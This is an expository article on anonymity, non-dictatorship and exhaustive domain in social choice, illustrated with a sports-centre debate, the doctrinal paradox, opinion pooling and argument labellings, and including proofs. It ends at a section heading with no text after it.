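# Anonymity, non-dictatorship and exhaustive domain as conditions on combining opinions in a structured debate

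## A structured debate and the three conditions on combining opinions

Anonymity, non-dictatorship and exhaustive domain are conditions on aggregation rules, the functions that turn the opinions of several agents into one collective opinion. The conditions come from social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. A rule has an exhaustive domain if it returns a result for every possible combination of opinions. It is anonymous if the result never depends on which agent holds which opinion, and non-dictatorial if no agent's opinion is always the result. Kenneth Arrow used exhaustive domain and non-dictatorship in his impossibility theorem of 1951, and Kenneth May used exhaustive domain and anonymity in his characterisation of majority rule in 1952. From 2010 on, researchers in formal argumentation, who study debates as networks of connected statements, applied the conditions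 to groups that must reach a collective view of a whole debate.

### The sports-centre debate

A structured debate consists of a proposal (the target), other statements that bear on it, and links that record how one statement leads to another. *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a neighbourhood deciding whether to build a modern sports centre. Besides the target, the debate has five statements: the centre would diminish the historical character of the neighbourhood, draw in more affluent residents and attract new business; the new residents and businesses together would reduce crime; and less crime would raise property values. There are six links, two of which lead from the sports centre to the loss of historical character. One of these two represents a general argument, and the other represents the argument that builders would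 have to demolish a listed building on the site.

Each agent gives every statement a number from −1 (fully negative) to 1 (fully positive), and every link a number from 0 (full disagreement with the reasoning) to 1 (full agreement). An opinion on this debate is therefore a set of twelve numbers. A smaller debate, with the target, one statement and the general link between them, is enough to show how the conditions work. Three agents hold these opinions on it:

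| Agent | Building the sports centre | Loss of historical character | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, who plays indoor sports | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2, who loves history | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3, who prefers horse riding | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

An opinion is a whole row, so agents 2 and 3 hold different opinions even though they oppose the centre equally strongly. They differ about the historical character and the link.

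A profile is a list of such rows, one for each agent, in a fixed order. An aggregation rule assigns one collective opinion to each profile in its domain, the set of profiles that it covers. List points out in *Social Choice Theory* that such a rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs for a fixed group and a fixed problem, not a set of instructions that somebody could extend to new cases. Majority rule in a group of two is therefore a different mathematical object from majority rule in a group of three.

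### The conditions in general form

Let X be the set of all possible opinions on a given debate and n the number of agents. A profile P = (O₁, …, Oₙ) is a member of Xⁿ, and an aggregation rule F is a function from a domain D ⊆ Xⁿ to X.

Exhaustive domain: D = Xⁿ.

F satisfies anonymity if F(P′) = F(P) whenever P and P′ are both in D and P′ = (O_σ(1), …, O_σ(n)) for some permutation σ of the agents.

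Non-dictatorship: there is no agent i such that F(P) = Oᵢ for every P in D.

An exhaustive domain can be large even for a small problem. In voting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), three alternatives allow 13 rankings if ties are included, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow wanted a procedure to cover all of them because people look for a procedure before they know what the voters prefer, and the less they know, the more profiles they must provide for. These profiles all concern one fixed set of alternatives, or one fixed debate, so a rule can have an exhaustive domain and still be of no use for another debate.

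Anonymity is a condition of equal treatment. Hansen (2009) presents May's theorem in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* and calls the permutation condition "egalitarian", which is perhaps the better word. The form has hardly changed since. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) states it the same way for rules that sort objects into categories, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes it as treating different evaluators equally. The clause "both in D" has no effect when the domain is exhaustive, because every reordering of a profile is then in D as well, but it matters a good deal on a smaller domain.

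The order of the quantifiers matters in the definition of non-dictatorship. A dictator is one particular agent, fixed beforehand, whose opinion is the result at every profile. A rule can return some agent's opinion at every profile and still have no dictator, as long as it is not always the same agent's. Arrow defines a dictator slightly differently, as someone whose strict preferences always prevail, though the preferences of others can still count wherever the dictator is indifferent. The restriction "for every P in D" also matters. *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019) considers rules only on the inputs that their domain permits, since a rule could otherwise count as non-dictatorial merely because it departs from one agent's opinion at inputs that can never occur.

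The three conditions apply whatever form an opinion takes. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) uses labels instead of the numbers in the sports-centre debate. Each agent marks each argument in (accepted), out (rejected) or undec (undecided). In the paper's example, three detectives consider a murder suspect. One argument places the suspect at a party, another places him at the crime scene, and these two attack each other. The crime-scene argument also attacks the presumption that he is innocent. The paper admits only complete labellings, in which an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. This leaves each detective three possible labellings: accept the party argument and the presumption of innocence and reject the crime-scene argument, do the reverse, or leave all three undecided.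 X therefore has three members, and an exhaustive domain for three detectives has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 profiles.

In the small sports-centre debate, X is instead the set of all triples with two numbers between −1 and 1 and one between 0 and 1. This set is infinite, so an exhaustive domain covers infinitely many profiles, but the wording of the three definitions stays the same. In *The aggregation of propositional attitudes*, Dietrich and List (2010) similarly let the value of a proposition come from either the set {0, 1}, for yes-or-no judgments, or the interval [0, 1], for probabilities, and state their conditions once for both.

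If X contains only complete labellings, a function into X always returns a complete labelling. Awad and colleagues instead let a rule return any labelling and make completeness of the result a separate condition, which they call collective rationality. Anonymity and non-dictatorship are defined the same way under either convention.

### Why anonymity implies non-dictatorship

Ganzer and colleagues remark that non-dictatorship follows directly from anonymity, and Awad and colleagues call it a weakening of anonymity. The argument is short but depends on premises that are easy to miss. Suppose F is anonymous and agent i is a dictator.

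1. Take a profile P in D at which agent i disagrees with some agent j, so that Oᵢ ≠ Oⱼ.
2. Let P′ be the profile in which i and j have exchanged opinions and everyone else has kept theirs, and suppose that P′ is in D too.
3. Since i is a dictator, F(P) = Oᵢ.
4. At P′ agent i holds Oⱼ, so F(P′) = Oⱼ.
5. P′ is a reordering of P, so by anonymity F(P) = F(P′).
6. Therefore Oᵢ = Oⱼ, which contradicts step 1.

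If agent 1 were a dictator in the sports-centre debate and exchanged rows with agent 2, the collective value for the centre would have to change from 0.9 to −0.5. But an anonymous rule gives the same value before and after the exchange.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that there are at least two agents, that they disagree at some profile in the domain, and that the swapped profile is also in the domain. One profile with a disagreement is enough for step 1, whichever agent is the possible dictator. If two agents hold different opinions, nobody can agree with both, so each agent disagrees with somebody. But step 2 then requires, for each agent, a swap with someone who disagrees with that agent.

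An exhaustive domain contains all of these profiles. If a and b are different opinions, both (a, b, …) and (b, a, …) are in Xⁿ. This assumes that X contains two different opinions, which is obvious for numbers but less so for labels. In a debate of two arguments where the first attacks the second and nothing attacks the first, the only complete labelling accepts the first and rejects the second. If agents may submit only complete labellings, there is exactly one profile, and a rule that returns that labelling is anonymous but makes every agent a dictator.

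Anonymity also fails to rule out dictatorship when there is only one agent. The only permutation of a single agent leaves everything in place, so every rule is anonymous, including the identity rule, F(O₁) = O₁, which is dictatorial. List excludes this case by assuming n ≥ 2, but the definition in Awad and colleagues allows this case because it requires only that the set of agents be non-empty.

Now let there be many agents, and let the domain D consist of unanimous profiles, (O, O, …, O). Suppose the rule F respects unanimity, meaning that it returns O whenever everyone holds O. Then F(P) = Oᵢ for every agent i at every profile P in D, so every agent is a dictator. This is harmless, because the agents never disagree. The rule is also anonymous, because reordering identical opinions changes nothing.

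Anonymity also doesn't rule out a dictator if the domain includes a disagreement but not the profile with the two opinions swapped. If D contains only the profile (a, b), with a ≠ b, the rule that returns a makes agent 1 a dictator but satisfies anonymity, since there is no second profile to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Aanund Hylland objected to non-dictatorship in single-profile models for a similar reason, that one person may just happen to be on the winning side of every issue.

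The encyclopedia also describes Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own, who sits on a committee of three and takes on the preferences of whoever is closest. The committee decides between each pair of options by majority. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers one option to another, so does his neighbour, and together they are a majority. Zelig is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only follows others and majority voting is fully anonymous. Step 2 fails here because exchanging Zelig's preferences with those of the third member, when the two differ, would leave Zelig at odds with both colleagues, and his character excludes every such profile. On an exhaustive domain, a dictator has to prevail even when everyone else opposes him, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

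### Non-dictatorship without anonymity

The converse implication fails, and a weighted average shows it. Let F(P) = 0.5·O₁ + 0.3·O₂ + 0.2·O₃, with each number in an opinion averaged separately. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result always stays within the permitted ranges and the domain is exhaustive. Here are the results for the sports centre, with a plain average for comparison:

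| Rule and profile | Building the sports centre | Loss of historical character | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, opinions as above | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.52 |
| Same weights, agents 1 and 2 having exchanged opinions | −0.08 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights, in either order | −0.03 | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Anonymity fails because the same three opinions yield collective support for the centre in the first row and collective opposition in the second, when the only change is who holds them. Non-dictatorship holds, and the first row is enough to prove it. A dictator's opinion would have to match the collective result at every profile, but the result in that row is 0.20 for the centre, and no agent gave it that value.

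Agent 1 is still powerful. If agent 1 values the centre at 1 and both others value it at −1, the result is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, so the other two can force a tie but cannot outweigh agent 1. Hansen describes a similar rule for votes, a majority rule that counts the first agent's vote twice. In a group of three, this rule also gives a tie when the other two vote against the first agent.

Anonymity excludes far more rules than non-dictatorship does, as the example of the three detectives shows. Their exhaustive domain has 27 profiles, and a rule that returns complete labellings picks one of three results at each, so there are 3²⁷ possible rules, about 7.6 trillion. Non-dictatorship excludes only three of these, one dictatorship for each detective. An anonymous rule must give the same result at profiles that are reorderings of one another. The 27 profiles fall into ten such groups, so only 3¹⁰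 = 59,049 of the possible rules are anonymous.

The difference between anonymity and non-dictatorship can determine whether a theorem holds. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that no anonymous rule for combining rankings into one ranking can both respect unanimous preferences and prevent voters from gaining by misreporting their rankings. The conflict disappears if non-dictatorship replaces anonymity, because in 2025 Athanasoglou and colleagues had already designed rules that meet both demands and have no dictator, though they are not anonymous.

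Whether a violation of anonymity is a fault depends on the agents. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) observes that anonymity is more open to question than unanimity, because the agents may be experts and some experts judge better than others. For a yes-or-no question that the agents judge independently, List gives an agent's best voting weight as proportional to log(p/(1−p)), where p is the known probability that the agent is right. If one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time, the first agent's weight is more than five times that of either of the others, so the two together can never outvote it. The weighted rule is then a dictatorship of the expert and is correct in 90 per cent of cases, while simple majority would be correct in about 79 per cent. Accuracy can therefore count against non-dictatorship as well as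 anonymity, at least where somebody knows how reliable the agents are.

### Anonymity and secrecy

An aggregation rule is anonymous if its result stays the same when the same opinions are reassigned among the agents. In everyday speech, by contrast, an anonymous opinion is one whose author is unknown. A roll-call vote decided by simple majority satisfies the condition, even though every name appears beside a vote. The weighted average above violates it even if the three agents never learn who said what, as long as whoever computes the average knows which row to multiply by 0.5. Secrecy guarantees anonymity only if the names are also hidden from the procedure that combines the opinions, because the procedure then cannot give agents different weights.

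In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a number of rounds, and then decide the outcome by majority vote. The usual prompts mark each answer as the model's own or a peer's. For cases in which a model and its peer had disagreed, the researchers measured how often the model switched to the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Since the debaters were copies of one model, the two rates should on average be equal if only the content of the answers matters. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rate of switching exceeded the rate of keeping by 0.608. After the researchers removed the identity markers, the difference was 0.024.

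Choi and colleagues call this intervention "response anonymization", which is a form of secrecy. The final majority vote satisfies the anonymity condition with or without the markers, because swapping two debaters' final answers never changes the count. Hiding who wrote each answer affects which answers the debaters bring to the vote, which the condition does not constrain.

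## Votes, linked judgements and averaged probabilities, 1951 to 2002

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether a group can derive one ranking of its options from its members' rankings, whatever those rankings are. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in 1785 that the obvious method, a majority vote on each pair of options, can fail. Suppose person 1 ranks three options A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking matches all of them.

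If nobody is indifferent between options, three people and three options give 6³ = 216 profiles, and the majorities form a circle at only twelve of them. Arrow nevertheless wanted a procedure that works at every profile. Instead of testing procedures one at a time, he wrote down conditions and asked which procedures meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in the form that became standard after the 1963 edition of his book:

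- Unrestricted domain: the procedure covers every possible list of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

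Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions if a finite group of at least two people has at least three options.

Condorcet's profile is also the key to a proof. A set of people is decisive if, for any x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does. If persons 1 and 3 are together decisive, the group ranks A above B, because both of them do. The group must also rank C. Either A is above C, which only person 1 wants, or C is at least level with A and therefore above B, which only person 3 wants. In either case, one person prevails against both others on one pair, and by independence will do so whenever the three divide in the same way on that pair.

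Suppose person 1 prevailed on A over C. Now suppose person 1 ranks A first, C second and B third, while the other two put C above both A and B. The group ranks A above C, as before, and C above B by the Pareto condition, so it ranks A above B. The other two can rank A and B in either order, so person 1 prevails on that pair regardless. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that person 1 is a dictator. By the Pareto condition, all three people together are decisive, and splitting them in the same way yields a decisive set of one or two. In a larger group, the splitting continues until one person is left.

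Unrestricted domain requires the procedure to handle every profile in this argument. Suppose instead that the options lie on a line, from left to right, and that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Then nobody ranks the middle option last. Condorcet's profile cannot occur, because in it somebody ranks each option last, whichever one is in the middle. On this smaller domain, majority voting among an odd number of people (three or more) meets the other four conditions.

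An exhaustive domain is easy to obtain on its own. In *Logical Frameworks for Multiagent Aggregation*, Grandi (2014) points out that a rule with a restricted domain can always be extended by giving all remaining profiles the same result. For example, one could keep majority voting wherever it produces a ranking and return A, B, C at the twelve other profiles. But this breaks independence. At Condorcet's profile the group would rank A above C. If person 3 then changed from C, A, B to C, B, A, the majorities would produce the ranking B, C, A, with C above A, although nobody had changed their mind about A and C.

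The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change there is "a new world and a new order", and that the new order need not resemble the old one. Later writers, among them Amartya Sen, take this as an objection to conditions that link results at different profiles, such as independence, and not to the requirement that a rule cover many profiles. The encyclopedia supports this reading, which seems right, since a rule could cover every profile and still treat each one separately.

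The proof uses non-dictatorship mainly to reach the contradiction at the end. Assuming such a weak condition makes the theorem stronger. If it assumed anonymity instead, it would leave open whether a group could avoid the contradiction by giving some members more influence than others.

### May's theorem

Kenneth May considered only two options, x and y, where no cycle can arise. Each voter i's vote, Dᵢ, is 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for indifference, and the collective result, F(D₁, …, Dₙ), takes the same three values. May proved that simple majority decision is the only rule with an exhaustive domain that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Neutrality requires that reversing every vote reverses the result: F(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −F(D₁, …, Dₙ). Positive responsiveness requires that if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one voter then moves towards x, the result is a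 win for x.

The proof is in three steps:

1. By anonymity, the result depends only on how many people vote 1, 0 and −1. Take a profile with equal numbers for x and y, and call its result r. Reversing every vote leaves the three numbers unchanged, so the result is still r. By neutrality it is also −r. Therefore r = 0.
2. Now let x lead by one vote. Changing one vote for x to indifference would produce a tie, with result 0. Changing it back moves that voter towards x, so by positive responsiveness the result is 1. The same step leads from a lead of one to a lead of two, and so on.
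3. By neutrality, y wins whenever it leads.

For each condition of May's theorem, Hansen gives a rule that breaks only that one. Requiring a two-thirds majority for x breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless the voters are unanimous breaks positive responsiveness, at least in larger groups. Adopting both options after a tied vote fails to give a single result at every profile, and counting the first person's vote twice breaks anonymity. In a group of three, this last rule has no dictator, so May's theorem, unlike Arrow's, would be false if it required non-dictatorship instead of anonymity.

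Even anonymity does not lead to majority rule when there are three or more options. May thought that the group's choices between pairs would settle its choices from larger sets. In a passage Hansen quotes, Arrow replied that this would be true only if the pairwise choices were transitive. With more than two options, plurality voting and adding up ranks also satisfy May's conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto condition, independence and a form of decisiveness on more domains than essentially any other voting rule. With several options, the case for majority rule therefore depends on which profiles one expects.

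### The doctrinal paradox

Neither theorem deals with opinions whose parts are logically connected, as the statements of a debate usually are. Legal scholars noticed the difficulty in courts with several judges. Suppose that a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q). Three judges accept this doctrine and vote as follows:

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
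|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Only judge 3 belongs to both the majority for p and the majority for q. The defendant is held liable if the court votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but not if it votes only on liability.

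List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme case in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Three employees who own their company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these premises, and no two reject the same one. Every premise therefore has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises commits the company to a sacrifice that all three employees reject.

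### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether the trouble was limited to majority voting. They model an opinion as the set of propositions an agent accepts. This set must be complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others it contains). The model does not represent degrees of confidence.

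Their theorem assumes at least two agents and an agenda with at least two atomic propositions p and q, the conjunction "p and q", and the negations of all three. No aggregation rule for this setting satisfies all of the following:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed opinions.
- Anonymity: permuting the agents leaves the result unchanged.
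- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which agents accept it, and in the same way for every proposition and every profile.
- Rational output: the collective opinion is always complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Systematicity is a demanding condition, as List and Pettit admit. It includes independence and also requires the group to treat premises and conclusions the same way.

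The three judges are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Systematicity and anonymity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many agents accept it. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q", so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it does not accept.

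For larger groups, List and Pettit add agents alternately, first one who accepts both premises, then one who rejects both. With an odd number of agents, the three propositions still have equal support, and the same argument applies. With an even number, "p and q" and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither, which is impossible. In a group of two, judges 1 and 3 would be enough to produce this contradiction.

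The proof relies on anonymity because different pairs of judges support the three propositions. Under the other conditions, a rule that gave some judges more weight would also fail, unless it made one of them a dictator. We can call a set of agents winning if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those agents accept it.

1. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is winning. If the agents in the set accept p, the rest accept not-p, and the group must accept exactly one of the two.
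2. If S and T are winning, so are the agents they have in common. Let S be the supporters of p and T the supporters of q. The group accepts both, and hence "p and q", which only the common members accept.
3. If S is winning, so is any larger set S′. Let S′ accept p and S accept q. Exactly the agents in S accept "p and q", so the group accepts it too, and hence p.
4. The whole group is winning. Otherwise the empty set would be winning by step 1, and then the whole group as well by step 3, which step 1 forbids.
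5. Suppose no agent is winning alone. By step 1, the set of everyone except agent i is winning, for each i. By step 2, so is the set of agents common to all these sets. But that set is empty, which contradicts steps 1 and 4.

So some agent forms a winning set alone. By steps 3 and 1, every set that contains this agent is winning and no other set is, so the group accepts exactly what this agent accepts. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, start from a later family of theorems of this kind, which require non-dictatorship and respect for unanimity instead of anonymity.

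A group that has to decide must give something up. For the court, the possibilities look like this:

| Rule | Contract | Breach | Liable | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every proposition | yes | yes | no | Rational output |
| Majority on the premises, conclusion deduced | yes | yes | yes | Systematicity |
| Judge 1 decides | yes | no | no | Anonymity |
| Accept or reject only unanimously | open | open | open | Completeness |
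| Majority, but only at aligned profiles | no result | no result | no result | Universal domain |

The last row uses a condition from List (2002), *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the agents can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of agents, the middle agent is then in the majority on every proposition, so majority voting returns that agent's opinion, which is consistent. The middle agent is not a dictator, because different agents can be in the middle at different profiles. The three judges cannot be lined up this way. Judge 3 would have to be at one end, as the only one who accepts liability. But judge 1 would have to be next to judge 3 because they agree on the contract, and judge 2 would have to be next to judge 3 because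 they agree on the breach, and a judge at the end has only one neighbour.

List and Pettit consider voting on premises promising when the group agrees on which propositions are the premises, but often it won't. Someone who is sure the defendant is not liable may reasonably take that as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

### Weighted averages of probabilities

List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside, but statisticians had been combining them since at least 1961, when Mervyn Stone described the linear opinion pool. Each agent i assigns a probability Pᵢ(A) to every event A, and the collective probability is

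P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to 1. This is the same kind of average as the one with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the sports-centre example.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, showed that two conditions lead to this formula. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, state the result for a rule that accepts every profile of probability functions over at least three states of the world. If the rule satisfies eventwise independence (the collective probability of an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event) and respects unanimity, it is a weighted average. The original papers used a slightly different unanimity condition, under which an event has collective probability zero if everyone gives it probability zero.

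The proof is short for three states a, b and c. By independence, each state has a function (D_a, D_b or D_c) that turns the list of the agents' probabilities for that state into its collective probability. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be such a list, and let 1 − x be the list (1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ).

1. By unanimity, each function turns a list of zeros into 0.
2. Let the agents give a the probabilities x, b zero and c the rest. Collective probabilities add up to 1, so D_a(x) + D_c(1 − x) = 1. Exchanging the roles of a and b gives D_b(x) + D_c(1 − x) = 1. Hence D_a = D_b, and by the same argument all three are one function D.
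3. Let the agents give a the probabilities x, b the probabilities y and c the rest. Then D(x) + D(y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1. By step 2, D(x + y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1 as well. Hence D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).
4. D(x) is therefore a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent. Each contribution is additive and stays between 0 and 1, so it must be proportional to that agent's probability: wᵢxᵢ. By unanimity the weights add up to 1.

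The third state is essential because step 3 does not apply with only two. Three agents estimating only the chance of rain could take the median of their probabilities, which satisfies both conditions but is not a weighted average. With three states, the medians need not sum to 1. If each of the three agents is certain of a different state, every state has median probability 0, whereas an equally weighted average gives each state one third.

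A dictatorship gives one agent a weight of 1 and the others 0. Non-dictatorship excludes only these n choices of weights. Anonymity requires every weight to be 1/n, because if agent i gives an event probability 1 and everyone else gives it 0, the result is wᵢ, which must be the same whichever agent i is.

Eventwise independence is the premise that is easier to dispute. In its favour, Dietrich and List point out that it prevents anyone from changing the collective probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda, and McConway proved that independence is equivalent to ruling out such changes. But independence also applies to artificial events such as "snow or wind", where it is hard to see why the group should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately.

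### The dispute over expert weights

Anonymity in a linear pool gives a glaciologist and a lawyer equal weight in a forecast about Arctic ice. The case for unequal weights is that the group wants to be right, and the glaciologist probably knows more. Dietrich and List distinguish this epistemic aim from the procedural aim of representing the members fairly, which would support equal weights.

Linear pooling serves the epistemic aim imperfectly because each agent's weight must be the same for every event, so a glaciologist cannot have more weight on ice than on law. Suppose agent 1 gives three states the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and agent 2 gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the group used only agent 1's probability for the first state and only agent 2's for the second, the two would add up to 1.6, which exceeds 1.

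Someone also has to set the weights, and weighting votes by each agent's probability of being right requires knowing that probability. If two forecasters were right in 14 and 12 of 20 past cases, their success rates differ by 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the record hardly shows which of them is better. Individual records wouldn't be enough to set the weights anyway, because two good experts who have read the same study bring less information than two who have read different ones. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* derives ideal weights for agents who share a prior and have seen different data, and treats separately the case in which their data are related.

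The agents could weight one another. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner built a theory of consensus on this idea in 1981. Each agent assigns weights to all the agents, replaces their own probability with the weighted average, and repeats this until the probabilities agree. If agent 1 gives weights of 0.8 to themselves and 0.2 to agent 2, and agent 2 gives 0.4 to agent 1 and 0.6 to themselves, agent 1 ends up with two thirds of the influence. This method establishes who sets the weights but doesn't supply evidence for them, and it gives more influence to agents who think highly of themselves.

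A weighted average can understate the combined evidence whatever the weights. Suppose two agents begin at 50 per cent, see independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 80 per cent. Each agent's evidence favours the event by four to one, so the combined odds are sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent, but every weighted average gives 80. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that any average that gives fixed positive weight to at least two different forecasts is under-confident. Dietrich and List accordingly recommend multiplying probabilities when the agents have private information, and conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one. If they are right, expertise is a weak reason for unequal weights within a linear pool, and a different kind of rule may be a better response to it.

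### Continuous rules on an interval and on a circle

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky replaced independence with continuity, which requires that a small change in one person's opinion never cause a jump in the result. Her *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences* (1980) traced part of the difficulty of collective choice to the shape of the space of possible opinions, such as whether it is an interval or a circle.

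If opinions are numbers between 0 and 1, the plain average is continuous and anonymous, and it respects unanimity. Opinions can also be compass directions. Someone who always wants to move the same way across a plane of options has a preference of this kind, and *Harmless Homotopic Dictators* represents such preferences as points on a circle. A natural rule for two agents is to take the direction halfway between theirs, along the shorter arc. If one agent is at 0° and the other at 179°, the result is 89.5°. If the second agent moves to 181°, the shorter arc is on the other side, and the result jumps to 270.5°.

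No continuous rule for combining two or more agents' positions on the circle satisfies both unanimity and anonymity. Suppose a continuous rule for two agents respects unanimity. If both agents turn once round the circle together, they agree throughout, so the result also goes round exactly once. One can deform this joint turn continuously into two separate turns, in which agent 1 goes round while agent 2 stands still, and then agent 2 goes round while agent 1 stands still. The total number of times the result goes round is a whole number, so it cannot change during the deformation. If the result goes round k times for agent 1's turn and m times for agent 2's, then k + m = 1. By anonymity k = m, so 2k = 1, which no whole number satisfies. For n agents the equation is nk = 1.

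Non-dictatorship, by contrast, is easy to satisfy on the circle. Suppose agent 1 holds direction x, agent 2 holds direction y, and the result is x + 30° · sin(y − x). This rule is continuous and returns x when the two agree. Otherwise the result usually differs from x, by at most 30°. Here k = 1 and m = 0. Agent 1 is not a dictator but has much more influence than agent 2.

The general condition is that the space be contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself, as an interval can but a circle cannot. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, proved that suitable rules exist if and only if the space of preferences is contractible. They present this as a generalisation of restrictions such as placing the options on a left-to-right line, which makes majority voting workable. Chichilnisky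 (1986), in *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences*, found that a large space of smooth preferences is not contractible because it contains a sphere in the relevant sense. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, showed that if a connected space of a suitably finite kind is not contractible, it has no suitable rule for any group size above one, though some infinitely complicated non-contractible spaces do have such rules.

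The circle example may help explain why numerical opinions are easier to combine than yes-or-no judgements. North and south, treated as arrows, average to the centre of the circle, which is not a direction. Similarly, if the judges' answers on p, q and liability are written as 1 for yes and 0 for no, they average to (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is not a set of yes-or-no judgements. But these numbers are consistent as probabilities, with one third each for "both", "contract only" and "breach only". The contradiction returns only if the court rounds each number to yes or no. A weighted average that always produced only 0s and 1s from such answers would have to give one agent a weight of 1. Otherwise some agent would have a weight strictly between 0 and 1, and if that agent alone accepted p, the average for p would equal that weight.

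The parallel is only partial, because yes-or-no opinions are isolated points and every rule on isolated points is continuous. Voting on the premises is also anonymous and returns any opinion that all three judges share. The court's problem therefore comes from systematicity, not from the shape of its space of opinions.

Using probabilities helps only where the average of permissible opinions is itself permissible. Suppose two agents both regard p and q as probabilistically independent. Agent 1 gives each a probability of 0.9, and therefore gives "p and q" 0.81. Agent 2 gives each 0.1, and the conjunction 0.01. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41, but two independent events with probability 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.25. Dietrich and List (2013) propose a numerical counterpart of voting on premises, which pools the probabilities of the basic events first and uses the results to constrain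 the rest. Here that method gives 0.25 if the group keeps the independence that both agents assume. Both sets of probabilities are consistent, so the group still has to choose between its members' average probability for the conclusion and the probability that follows from their averaged premises.

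## Combining accept, reject and undecided labels, 2010 to 2017

### Attack graphs and complete labellings

The judges in the doctrinal paradox had to answer yes or no to every proposition. Formal argumentation also lets agents remain undecided, and it replaces logical implication with a single relation, attack. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 model, a debate is a finite set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each attack. The model does not represent the content of the arguments.

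A debate about the sports centre might have five arguments. Argument c is the case for building it. Argument a is that the centre would be too noisy, and b is that it would cost too much. Both attack c. The reply to a is a′, that thick walls would keep the noise in, and the reply to b is b′, that a grant would cover the cost. Each reply and its objection attack each other.

Agents again label each argument in, out or undec. In a complete labelling, an argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if any attacker is in, and undec otherwise. In the sports-centre debate, an agent can accept a, accept a′ or leave both undecided, and has the same three choices for b and b′. These choices determine the label of c, so only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 3⁵ = 243 possible labellings are complete.

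Rahwan and Tohmé (2010), in *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments*, asked how agents with different complete labellings of one graph can reach a collective labelling. Each labelling is a legitimate point of view, because its holder can answer every attack on the arguments they accept. The graph alone therefore does not determine which agent is right. Awad and colleagues, who extended this work, compare the agents to jurors, who only have to evaluate the arguments after the lawyers have presented them all.

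### The three conditions for labellings

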